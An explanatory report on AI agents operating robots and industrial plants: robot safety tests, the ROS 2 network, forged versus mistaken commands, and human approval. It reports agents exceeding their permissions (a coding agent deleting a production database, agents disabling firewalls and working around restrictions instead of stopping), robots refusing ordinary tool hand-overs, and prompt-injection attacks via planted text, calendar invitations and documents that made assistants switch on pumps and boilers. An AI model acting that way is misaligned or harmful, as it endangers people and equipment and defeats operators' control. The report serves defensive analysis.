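| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
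| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

LEASH made every model safer, and for the two best OpenAI models it lengthened the average simulated run by only four seconds, to 249 seconds. But 13 runs are very few. A robot that did harm in one run out of five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 13 runs without doing any.

The four models with a perfect record on the real arm each completed 11 of the 13 tasks. All four missed the same two, which were to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to hand somebody a small knife. The models mostly declined or never started these tasks, although two of them had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. A robot that won't pass a tool to a colleague is safe in that moment but not very useful to work with, and its owner may be tempted to loosen the policy.

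GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 caused some of their harm through unstable movement rather than bad judgement. Both hit the tabletop with the real arm, and Grok 4.7 also struck a camera. Zhu and colleagues advise against using either model with physical robots. An ordinary limit on force or working area would make such collisions less dangerous.

### Misleading signs and false warnings

Because a robot reads its surroundings, attackers can plant instructions there as well as in documents. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists the routes researchers have tried, including visible text, speech, web pages, the robot's memory and messages from other agents. Some of RoboRisk's simulated and physical tasks put a false instruction in the scene, for instance on a note or a tablet screen.

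The better models now resist simple attempts to mislead them quite well. Excluding GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, Zhu and colleagues saw one attempt succeed in 116 runs without LEASH, a rate of less than 1 per cent. In that run, GPT-6.1 Sol picked up a knife instead of the ketchup because of text on a screen. The same models did harm often, and at a much higher rate, in ordinary tasks that needed a careful route, even though nobody was trying to mislead them.

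In November DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test of whether a robot model resists dangerous requests disguised as routine ones. It separately reported 99.5 per cent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82 per cent for the reasoning model it released in July. EconoTimes points out that DeepMind did not describe the 99.5 per cent as an ASIMOV-Jailbreak score, so other laboratories can't yet compare their models' scores with it.

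Both results cover a fixed set of attempts, whereas an attacker can keep trying. If each new attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A robot in a public place gives strangers many opportunities to try, and it can't lock them out as a website can.

An attacker may also exploit the robot's caution. *AuthGuard-R* describes attacks that keep a robot stopped or distracted with false but plausible warnings. A stricter safety policy probably makes these attacks easier, because the robot then halts on weaker evidence. Stopping a hospital delivery robot may only delay medicine, but a false sign that stops a vehicle on a level crossing could get it hit by a train.

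### ROS 2 and the network inside the robot

A careful model can't protect against a command that reaches the motors without passing through the model. Many research and commercial robots use ROS 2, free middleware that carries messages between a robot's programs. A program publishes messages on named topics, and others subscribe to the topics they need. For example, the camera's program might publish images on one topic, while the program that drives the wheels reads speeds from another.

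By default, ROS 2 programs find each other automatically over the network, and any of them can publish on any topic. A topic's name describes the content of its messages, much like a CAN frame's identifier, so the program that controls the wheels accepts a speed from any program that publishes one. This did little harm when the robot was alone in a laboratory. If the robot has a wireless connection, an intruder who gets onto the network may be able to move it, just as researchers could operate a car's brakes once they reached its internal network.

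ROS 2 has security features, but they are off by default. When the owner turns them on, each program receives a certificate and a signed list of the topics it may use, which together provide authentication and authorisation. The owner could let the language model's program publish requests for movement, and let only a program that checks those requests publish to the wheels. The owner also has to choose the strict setting, because the permissive one lets a program without credentials start without protection.

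False messages can also lead the model to make wrong decisions. *AuthGuard-R* cites an attack in a ROS 2 setting that used fabricated sensor data as well as visible text and sound. A model that receives a fabricated image of an empty room has no reason to stop, however well its developers trained it. Even with ROS 2 security switched on, the protection often ends at the motor controllers, which may be connected by a CAN cable.

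### Flaws in robots already on sale

In spring 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree, a Chinese company, had shipped its Go1 robot dogs with an undocumented remote-access service that outsiders could use to reach robots over the internet. Unitree blamed the misuse of a key for another company's service and shut the service down.

That September, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup of several newer Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. The robots all encrypted their setup messages with the same key, so anyone who had it could take over a robot within radio range and use that robot to attack others near it. Makris and Finisterre said they went public after Unitree stopped answering them. Later that month, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates. Around the same time,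 Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot security, reported that the G1 regularly sent data about itself to servers in China without notifying its owner.

A case from February 2026 involved many more machines, though weaker ones. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller, and found he could also access about 7,000 belonging to other people, including their cameras. DJI's servers checked who he was but not which robots were his, so they had authentication without authorisation. DJI said it had already found the flaw itself, and closed it with two updates that month.

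None of these flaws involved a robot's judgement. Laboratories that test models don't look for them, and a buyer who relies on a good safety score could easily miss them. The makers responded, though Unitree did so only after publication, and a robot stays vulnerable until it receives the update.

### Stop functions, force limits and legged robots

Industrial robots already have a safety layer that no model controls. ISO 10218, the main international standard, requires an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which sensors such as a light curtain can trigger. Some stops cut the power at once. Others bring the arm to a controlled stop first, then either cut the power or leave it on while a separate function checks that the arm stays still. The 2025 edition also covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety.

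For robots that share a space with people, ISO published the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 in 2016, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has absorbed most of it. It offers two main ways to protect somebody near a moving arm. The robot can limit its force, for instance to 140 newtons when it presses a hand against a surface and 65 newtons on the face. Or it can keep its distance. If a person approaches at speed v and the robot moves towards them at speed w, the robot needs t seconds to react and s seconds to stop, and it travels d metres while stopping, then the distance has to be at least

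v × (t + s) + w × t + d

plus a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms. With a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, a robot moving at 1 metre a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stop that takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres, the result is 0.89 metres.

The formula shows why a language model can't replace the sensor. In Zhu and colleagues' first trials, GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds to judge one action. With that delay, the robot would have to start stopping when the person was almost 53 metres away. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Phillip Isola of MIT expects that this kind of delay can be overcome, but lists it among the present limits, along with lower reliability in safety-critical work. LEASH uses a much faster model for its checks, but runs them before an action or at a few chosen moments rather than continuously.

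Legged robots don't fit the existing rules well, because the most dependable stop in ISO 10218 cuts the power, and a humanoid without power falls. Since 2025, ISO's robotics committee has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Until it is in force, makers have to base their safety case on general machinery rules. They can have the robot sit down or kneel before its motors switch off, or keep people out of the area where it might fall. A fence is the simplest option, but it prevents the robot from working among people.

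### Whether anyone can certify a model's judgement

Safety engineers object that nobody can certify a model's trained caution. An inspector can measure a force limit, which applies to every movement, but caution learned from examples may disappear in a scene that nobody tested or after the next update.

The available evidence falls far short of the usual standard. Robot standards have long required most safety functions to have less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. GPT-6 Astra's 276 harmless simulated runs with LEASH amount to about 19 hours. A laboratory would need about 3 million hours of testing without a failure to show the same rate with 95 per cent confidence, which is 125 days of continuous operation by a thousand robots. It would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model, and DeepMind went from Gemini Robotics 2 to 2.5 in less than four months.

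Roboticists reply that fixed limits can't detect a dangerous request. Zhu and colleagues point out that a planner can find a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. The force limits have a similar gap, because they work in a factory only when an engineer knows in advance which tool the arm will hold and can assess it. A household robot may hold a sponge and then a cleaver. A push of 10 newtons is harmless with the sponge, but on one square millimetre of blade it produces the same pressure as 1,000 newtons on a square centimetre.

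Both arguments are sound, and they concern different hazards. Where a fixed limit exists, the model's judgement only reduces how often the robot needs that limit, just as a gateway reduces how often a plant needs its safety system. An owner shouldn't count on the model's judgement for more than that. Simplex also works here for hazards that engineers can describe in terms of position and speed, such as collisions, but it can't help with a food allergy.

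When no fixed limit guards against a hazard, each time the model misjudges it, an accident follows. A household robot that does 50 jobs a day, one in 1,000 of them hazardous in this way, faces about 18 such jobs a year. If it misjudges 11 per cent of them, as GPT-6 Astra did alone in simulation, it will cause about two accidents a year. At 1 per cent, it will cause about one every five and a half years. Most households could tolerate that rate if the accident were a phone in a bowl of water, but not if it were a toddler with a knife, so for now knives should be kept in a drawer that the robot can't open.

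## Whether forged commands or mistaken agents are the greater danger

Signing control messages stops a stranger from forging a command, but a misled or mistaken agent can still send a bad command with a valid signature. How an owner should divide spending between signing messages and restricting the agent therefore depends on which danger is greater. Outsiders have caused all the confirmed physical harm so far, but few agents have had permission to operate equipment.

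### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to misuse its own authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recalls an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

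The customer had no authority over that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters" and cannot separate their authority. Authentication would not have helped, because the system had correctly identified the program that was writing. It also made no difference whether the customer meant harm.

An agent that can change the water tank's level is in the same position as the compiler. The plant has authorized it to make that change, but the maintenance log it reads may contain text from a contractor or an intruder. If that text leads the agent to choose a dangerous level, the command still passes the gateway's credential check and the PLC's signature check.

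Tymshare first gave programs a way to declare which authority they were using. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file became so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen logical operators in them. He preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not direct output to the billing file without a capability for it.

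A plant can apply the idea by attaching permissions to each job. When an operator asks for a new level in tank 2, the request carries permission to change tank 2 and nothing else. A request to summarise the log carries no write permission, so an attacker who plants text in the log has none to misuse. The method helps less when one job needs both access to the log and write permission, for instance when the agent has to read the log to choose the tank's level.

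NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can work out on whose behalf each line of a compiler acts, but a language model receives the operator's request and the log as one stream of text, and NCSC argues that the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The Record reports that the traditional fixes for confused deputies therefore don't apply to language models. This is right about the model itself but too strong for the system around it, because an agent without write permission can't write, however confused it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's conclusion that a language model may not be a good fit for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

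### A simulated pump and a real boiler

*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, a July 2025 post by the blogger veganmosfet, shows how an AI agent could be tricked into operating plant equipment. The blogger built a simple imitation of a Siemens SCADA system and connected Claude to it through an open-source MCP server. Asked only to summarise a document, Claude also followed an instruction hidden in it and issued a command to switch on a pump. The server had no bug, and Claude used access it was supposed to have.

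The post opens with a story in which an engineer's factory pump starts at the wrong time and damages several machines. The story is an illustration, and neither the factory nor the pump exists. In 2026, a podcast description retold it as physical damage at a real site, which would have been the first known case of its kind. What the blogger actually found is that Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, obeyed a document when it had write access to a mock-up. This is reason enough for the blogger's advice to make such agents read-only by default and to require confirmation for every action. (The engineer in the story had grown tired of confirming and had told the software to accept every request.)

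Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used text in calendar invitations to mislead Google's Gemini assistant, which controlled smart-home devices in an apartment. After the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant switched on a boiler, opened the windows or turned on the lights. The researchers used only their own accounts.

An attacker would have needed the user's email address but no access to the home network. The assistant was properly logged in, so the devices received genuine commands from a permitted sender. Google had tried to separate the assistant's parts, and the part that read the calendar couldn't direct the part that controlled the home. But the main model directed both and read what the calendar part returned. It therefore used the user's authority to act on a stranger's text, a mistake similar to that of Hardy's compiler.

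The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. By June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) was warning of hidden instructions in emails, documents and calendar invitations. In a statement included in the researchers' paper, Google says it deployed three fixes to all users before the paper was published: more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. The statement also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a live product.

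Nassi and colleagues rated the open windows a critical risk, because someone could photograph the user at home, and the boiler a high one. They calculated that combining defences they discuss would reduce these ratings to medium and low. They based the lower ratings on estimates of the skill, equipment and time an attacker would then need, and did not test them by attacking the improved product. Google later wrote that this is not the kind of problem you "solve" and move on from.

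Both demonstrations used models that are now well out of date. In Zhu and colleagues' robot tests of November 2026, only one of 116 simple attempts to mislead the better models succeeded. Planted text, at least in its simple forms, is therefore a much less reliable attack than it was in 2025.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also misuse their permissions when nobody has misled them. In April 2026, with no outsider involved, a coding agent deleted the main database and latest backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes this to a misinterpreted routine task and reports a 30-hour outage. In Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the company complains that the agent had found a connection unrelated to its work that let it delete data, and that no confirmation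 was required. Permissions limited to the task would have prevented the deletion.

Researchers at UC Riverside, Microsoft, Nvidia and other organisations found that agents operating desktop computers often pursue a task regardless of context. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026) lists deleted databases, falsified documents and disabled firewalls among the results. A disabled firewall would matter a great deal in a plant that relies on it to keep the agent away from the PLCs.

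Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of them involved working around a restriction instead of stopping. Equipment owners therefore can't count on an agent to give up when a gateway refuses its command. These incidents don't show how often an agent would mishandle a pump. Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal, and websites lack both a plant's interlocks and its capacity to injure people.

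There is no publicly confirmed case of an agent causing physical harm with equipment it had permission to operate. Self-driving cars have injured and killed people, but their software is built for driving and is not an agent in the sense used here. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) records the closest case in the incident lists, in which Claude ruined a controller during Forescout's test. But the researchers were directing an attack on that device, so the damage wasn't a permitted agent's mistake.

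Commentators rely on hypothetical cases. After the PocketOS deletion, one told Security Magazine that an agent in charge of a building might have killed people by locking them in and setting the temperature to 200 degrees. An article on longform.social suggests that a well-intentioned engineer or a flawed update script, rather than hackers, may cause the next great infrastructure failure. It reasonably adds that an AI system may miss subtle changes an experienced manager would notice. Neither source cites an incident involving physical equipment.

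### Comparing the two records

Recorded outside attacks go back more than 25 years. They have spilled sewage in Maroochy Shire, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, cut power in Kyiv and left apartments in Lviv without heat. Not all of these attackers forged commands, and signing the traffic would have done little against Stuxnet, the malware used at Natanz, so the total for outside attacks overstates what signing could have prevented.

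The record also includes the Monterrey intruder's use of Claude, which the water utility had not authorized to do anything. According to SecurityWeek, Dragos cautioned in its account of the case that adversaries could not currently use AI to carry out attacks on industrial systems independently.

A clean record for permitted agents would be reassuring if many of them had been operating equipment for years. CISA still placed language models mostly in business offices in December 2025, and the OPC Foundation's server for agents had 165 downloads when it was listed in September. If n agent-years pass without an accident, the true rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

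3 ÷ n accidents per agent-year

If 200 agents each had write access for one year without an accident, the true rate could still be one accident per 67 agent-years, which no plant would accept for serious accidents.

Outside attacks look rare by comparison. Suppose ten attacks with physical effects are publicly known from the past 25 years, among 100,000 sites with control networks. That is one attack per 250,000 site-years. If only one such attack in a hundred becomes public, the true rate is one per 2,500 site-years. Owners would need about 7,500 agent-years without an accident to show that agents cause physical harm no more often than that. The number of sites and the share of hidden attacks are guesses, but the absence of known accidents is not yet enough to show that agents are the smaller danger at a plant that uses them.

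The allowance for hidden attacks is necessary because public records of incidents are incomplete. Idaho National Laboratory's *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents* states that most events are not reported to the public. Control Global's *Databases for actual control system cyber incidents exist* describes the incident databases as patchy. One of the first, the Repository of Industrial Security Incidents, was last updated in early 2015, long before language models were connected to PLCs. Manufacturers keep their own case histories but can't share them.

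Organisations can also misclassify incidents. Control Global notes that sophisticated attackers can make an attack look like a malfunction, and staff in Maroochy Shire mistook an attack for a malfunction for weeks. Energy Central's *Critical infrastructure cybersecurity incident reporting is not working* argues that organisations don't recognise unintentional control-system incidents as cyber incidents, and so don't share them. If an agent overfills a tank and the PLC's log shows only that the gateway wrote a value, the plant may blame the sensor or the operator.

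Across industry as a whole, attackers are the greater danger today, because they have caused real damage and most plants have no agent that can operate equipment. Mistakes probably account for more of the danger at a plant that gives an agent write access. An agent that changes setpoints every five minutes has about 105,000 chances a year to get one wrong, while an attack on any one plant is rare. But an attacker looks for the most harmful command, and most mistakes do far less harm. If a plant has one $5,000 mistake a year and one $2 million attack every 200 years, attacks still cost it more, at an average of $10,000 a year.

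A misled agent combines the dangers of forged commands and mistaken agents, because an outsider chooses the command and a permitted sender delivers it. An owner who connects an agent therefore faces both dangers, since the agent gives outsiders another way to issue commands and they can still forge commands directly.

### Which danger each view addresses

The five views differ partly because their supporters have different senders in mind.

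| Where the main protection sits | Forged command from an outsider | Bad command from a permitted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents kept out of the control path | Blocked only on the path that the one-way gateway closes | Blocked, though a person may follow bad advice |
| Proof of origin on every message | Blocked, if devices reject unsigned messages | Not blocked, unless the sender's role forbids the action |
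| A gateway that checks each command | Not blocked if the outsider reaches the equipment directly | Blocked if it breaks a rule; a wrong but permitted value passes |
| A separate safety system | Harm limited, for hazards that engineers foresaw | The same |
| Safety built into the robot and its model | Only the robot's physical limits help | Less likely, and physical limits reduce the harm |

The supporters of signing and of gateways therefore disagree less than they seem to. A gateway that checks agents' commands is useful only in a plant that has agents, and such a plant needs one from the first day, even if every message is correctly signed. The safety engineers can stay out of this dispute, but they need to know how often bad commands will arrive.

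### Incident reports and trials

Better incident reports would answer part of the question. For each incident, investigators would have to establish whether the command came through the agent or bypassed it. If it came through the agent, they could distinguish a misled agent from a mistaken one only by knowing what it had been asked to do and what it had read beforehand. That information has to come from the log at the gateway or above. Someone would also have to count the agents with write access, because ten accidents among 100 agents call for a very different response than ten among a million.

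New laws will require only some of these reports. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. An agent that confuses tank 2 with tank 12 exploits no vulnerability, so the manufacturer would normally not have to report the mistake. Unless owners report such mistakes voluntarily, outsiders will keep looking like the only danger in the public record.

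Owners can measure an agent's mistakes without waiting for accidents, by running trials on real pumps and tanks set up so that nothing dangerous can happen. In the earlier pressure vessel example, the agent and its checks were allowed to let through only about one dangerous change in a million. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that they meet this limit takes about 3 million changes without a dangerous one. A single test rig making a change every five minutes would need more than 28 years, but 100 rigs could finish in about 15 weeks. Counting the commands that the gateway refuses would give useful results much sooner, because it would show how often the agent goes wrong before any check corrects it.

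Trials can't measure the danger from outsiders in the same way. Testers can plant misleading text in logs and send forged messages to the PLCs, and they should do both on the same equipment to compare the damage. But the result depends on how skilled the testers are, and a real attacker may be better. Only the incident reports can provide an estimate of how often outsiders will try.

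## Whether people can stop a bad command in time

A bad command can harm equipment only if nothing stops it, whether an intruder forged it or an agent sent it by mistake. The agencies' guidance on AI in OT calls for a person to be able to intervene. Advocates of automatic checks reply that people are too slow or stop paying attention. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* argues that people who approve a coding agent's actions no longer provide meaningful control. Who is right depends on how fast the equipment can do harm and how many decisions a person has to make in a day.

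### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, uses the IEC 61508 definition and adds that a safety system should be fast enough even in the worst conditions.

Engineers disagree about when this time ends. In EEMUA's definition, it ends when the hazardous event occurs. In the definition quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, it ends earlier, at the deadline for completing the action that prevents the event. If a vessel keeps heating for two minutes after its steam valve shuts, this time is two minutes shorter under the second definition. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the IEC 61511 committee says that people often misuse the term. The committee therefore created another one, "maximum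 equipment response time", for the standard's next edition.

A person can use only part of the process safety time. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides it at the point where a safety function trips, because only the time after that point is available for the response. An operator similarly loses the time before the alarm sounds:

time left = process safety time − detection − understanding − action

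Suppose an agent sets the level of a large storage tank to 35 metres, and the inlet valve opens fully. The water starts at 3.5 metres, rises by 2.5 centimetres a minute and overflows at 4.5 metres, after 40 minutes. An alarm sounds at 3.9 metres, after 16 minutes. The operator takes another 8 minutes to check a second gauge and find the wrong setpoint. Correcting it on the SCADA screen takes seconds, but that may not work if an intruder has taken over the screen, so this estimate allows 10 minutes for somebody to walk to the tank and close a valve by hand.

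In another plant, an agent shuts a valve on a long pipeline too quickly, and the pressure surge damages the pipe after 4 seconds.

| | Tank | Pressure surge |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety time | 40 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Detection | 16 minutes | 1 second |
| Understanding | 8 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Action | 10 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Time left | 6 minutes | 32 seconds too late |

Even an operator who understood the surge instantly would act two seconds too late. The pipeline therefore needs protection that works without a person, such as a valve built to close slowly, a relief valve, or a verified controller that takes over automatically.

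The tank's operator has enough time only if the alarm works. An intruder who falsified the tank's level reading, as Stuxnet did with readings at Natanz, could keep the alarm from sounding. A float switch wired directly to a bell would avoid this. The owner could also gain eight minutes by setting the alarm at 3.7 metres, but that would probably cause more false alarms.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

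EEMUA Publication 191, an alarm guide, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for one operator, one every five minutes as manageable, and one every two minutes as likely to be too demanding. The American standard ISA-18.2 has a similar limit of about 300 alarms a day.

Alarms arrive much faster in an emergency. HSE found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, or one every 2.4 seconds. An operator facing alarms at that rate may not even see the tank's alarm within the 8 minutes that the budget allows for understanding it.

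An agent that asks permission for every change adds to this load. If it adjusts setpoints every five minutes, it sends 288 requests a day, which would take up EEMUA's entire manageable rate and leave no room for real alarms. Approving a request may take less effort than dealing with an alarm, but it still interrupts the operator. CISA warns that AI systems may also raise false alarms, which distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

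### Approvals without reading

Most of the recent data on how people approve agents' actions comes from programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93 per cent of its permission requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

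The later article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An AI model used as an automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

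People added very little to the automatic check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, which would raise the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. A tired person reviewing commands after an automatic check therefore adds less protection than the two separate success rates suggest.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The automatic check also did worse in an earlier test on real cases, where it missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment does not contradict this advice, because a person who reviews two important changes a day is in a very different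 position from one who has just clicked through 50 requests.

Even careful people may approve actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others. The sample was not representative and the habits were self-reported, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about the danger is enough.

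People can approve a bad command because the request doesn't make its effect clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request gave the user too little information, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. An operator asked to approve "write 35,000 to cell 12" faces a similar problem. The operator would be much less likely to approve the command by mistake if the request said "Raise tank 2 to 35 metres; it overflows at 4.5."

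A long run of approvals isn't a good reason for an owner to give the agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, not because they trust the agent more.

Plant operators may well be more careful than programmers, since they have training and know that a mistake can injure someone. But Wu and colleagues cite research from before coding agents in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings and monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks. Control room operators face both repeated warnings and competing tasks during a plant upset.

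### Approving a command, approving a plan and watching

When an operator has to approve a command before it runs, the process safety time has not started while they decide. An operator could protect even the pipeline by refusing a command that would shut its valve too quickly, as long as they read it. The owner also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. An unanswered request to change the process should expire, because a pump may have started or stopped since the agent sent it. As with rate limits, commands that only make the plant safer should be exempt from approval.

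Alternatively, an operator can approve a plan with limits, for example a day's pumping schedule that keeps tank 2 between 2.0 and 4.0 metres. The gateway then enforces those limits on each command. People seem to read plans more closely than single requests, since Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Some users may have rejected plans because they wanted a different result, so these figures don't show that they would catch a dangerous plan. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. A pumping schedule should therefore end automatically if a pipe bursts or a pump fails.

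The third possibility is to let the agent act while an operator watches and can stop it. The full time budget applies here. Stopping the agent may also not be enough, because the PLC would keep filling the tank towards the last setpoint it received. The stop function has to cut off the agent and restore a safe setpoint, both without the agent's cooperation.

| Human oversight | Suitable processes | Example | Main weakness |
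|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each command | Rare changes that can wait and are hard to reverse | Starting a turbine | People stop reading if there are many requests |
| Approving a plan with limits | Frequent changes within a range that engineers understand | A day's pumping schedule | Conditions may change after approval |
| Watching, with power to stop | Slow processes that staff can easily correct | Filling a large tank | It needs a working alarm and an operator with time to respond |

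A plant can use all of these for different equipment. None of them replaces automatic protection where a bad command would cause harm within seconds, because an operator will eventually approve something dangerous.

### An agent that decides when to restart equipment

Security teams face the same shortage of time after a break-in. In the Booz Allen test that Townsend described, AI models reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Defenders are much slower. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, respondents said they had detected 41 per cent of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* cites a Dragos estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of OT networks have any monitoring.

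This encourages owners to let software respond by itself. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to respond to attacks this way at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. They built a software replica of a small plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. They attacked it for 14 days of running time and recorded the network traffic in 40,000 30-second periods. They used these recordings to build a faster simulator, where the agent learned by trial and error. One training run covered 5 million simulated periods, almost five years of plant time.

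Every 30 seconds, the agent, which isn't a language model, receives six counts of the data packets passing between parts of the network. It has no direct information about the intruder or the water. The best version uses the counts to maintain 500 guesses about how far the intruder has got. The agent can then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset restarts the equipment and changes its credentials and network address, which locks the intruder out but can interrupt the process.

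This version did almost as well against three kinds of simulated attacker as one that could see the complete state of the network. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that this version bases its guesses on a model of how the attacker behaves. A real intruder may behave differently. Le and Stadler didn't test other networks or kinds of attack, and they left operational safety for future work.

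The agent learned when to restart equipment from costs that Le and Stadler chose. A tank under the intruder's control costs 10 points per period, and resetting its process costs 3. If the intruder would otherwise control the tank for ten periods, or five minutes, then as a rough guide a reset is worthwhile when

probability of an intrusion × 10 × 10 > 3

or whenever the probability is above 3 per cent. At that threshold, 97 out of 100 resets would be unnecessary. This may be acceptable for a water tank that restarts in a minute. Restarting a chemical reactor can take days and is itself a dangerous operation. If a reset cost 90 points, the agent should wait until it was 90 per cent sure.

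Le and Stadler report total costs during attacks, not how often the agent would restart a healthy plant. Even a low rate of false alarms would add up, because a year contains about 1.05 million 30-second periods. If the agent raised a false alarm in one period out of 10,000, it would restart something without reason about 105 times a year. A plant with one real intrusion every ten years would then have more than a thousand false alarms for each intrusion. CISA asks owners to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real events. An intruder who learned which traffic sets off the agent's alarms could also send that traffic to keep the plant shut down.

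In Anthropic's coding tool, a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry once, so automatic blocking makes sense even when the check is imperfect. The closest equivalent in a plant is cutting the connection to the office network. If the plant's lower levels can run without those above, a mistaken cut delays some reports but doesn't stop production. Software could cut the connection automatically and let an operator decide whether to restart a process. Pogorelec suggests an even simpler use of the research, showing staff the estimated probability that an intruder has taken over each computer.

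### Running the plant by hand

After operators stop an agent, the plant has to run without it. CISA advises owners to provide a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. Conventional automation is much easier, since the PLCs can keep controlling the tanks while operators set the levels on the SCADA screen. If an intruder has also taken over the SCADA system, staff may have to read gauges and turn valves themselves.

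Few practitioners are confident that their plants could run manually for long. In the SANS survey of 696 practitioners, only 15 per cent said they could fully sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they partly could, and 40 per cent didn't know. In a smaller group of security chiefs, all expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of the office systems, and 62 per cent expected to use manual controls temporarily. These are self-assessments, and the two groups answered different questions, but the practitioners are closer to the work.

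*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, on 17 November 2026, argues that the ability to keep operating should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. It cites the 15 per cent figure, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The coalition also wants the government to support AI-based defences for OT. An owner who adopts those defences needs the manual fallback even more, because a false alarm could take the central control system offline.

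Manual operation takes many people. If staff had to visit each of Maroochy Shire's 142 pumping stations twice a day, at half an hour per visit including the drive, they would need 142 hours, or about 18 eight-hour shifts, every day. A utility might manage that for a weekend by cancelling leave, but *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the longest shutdown in the survey lasted a year.

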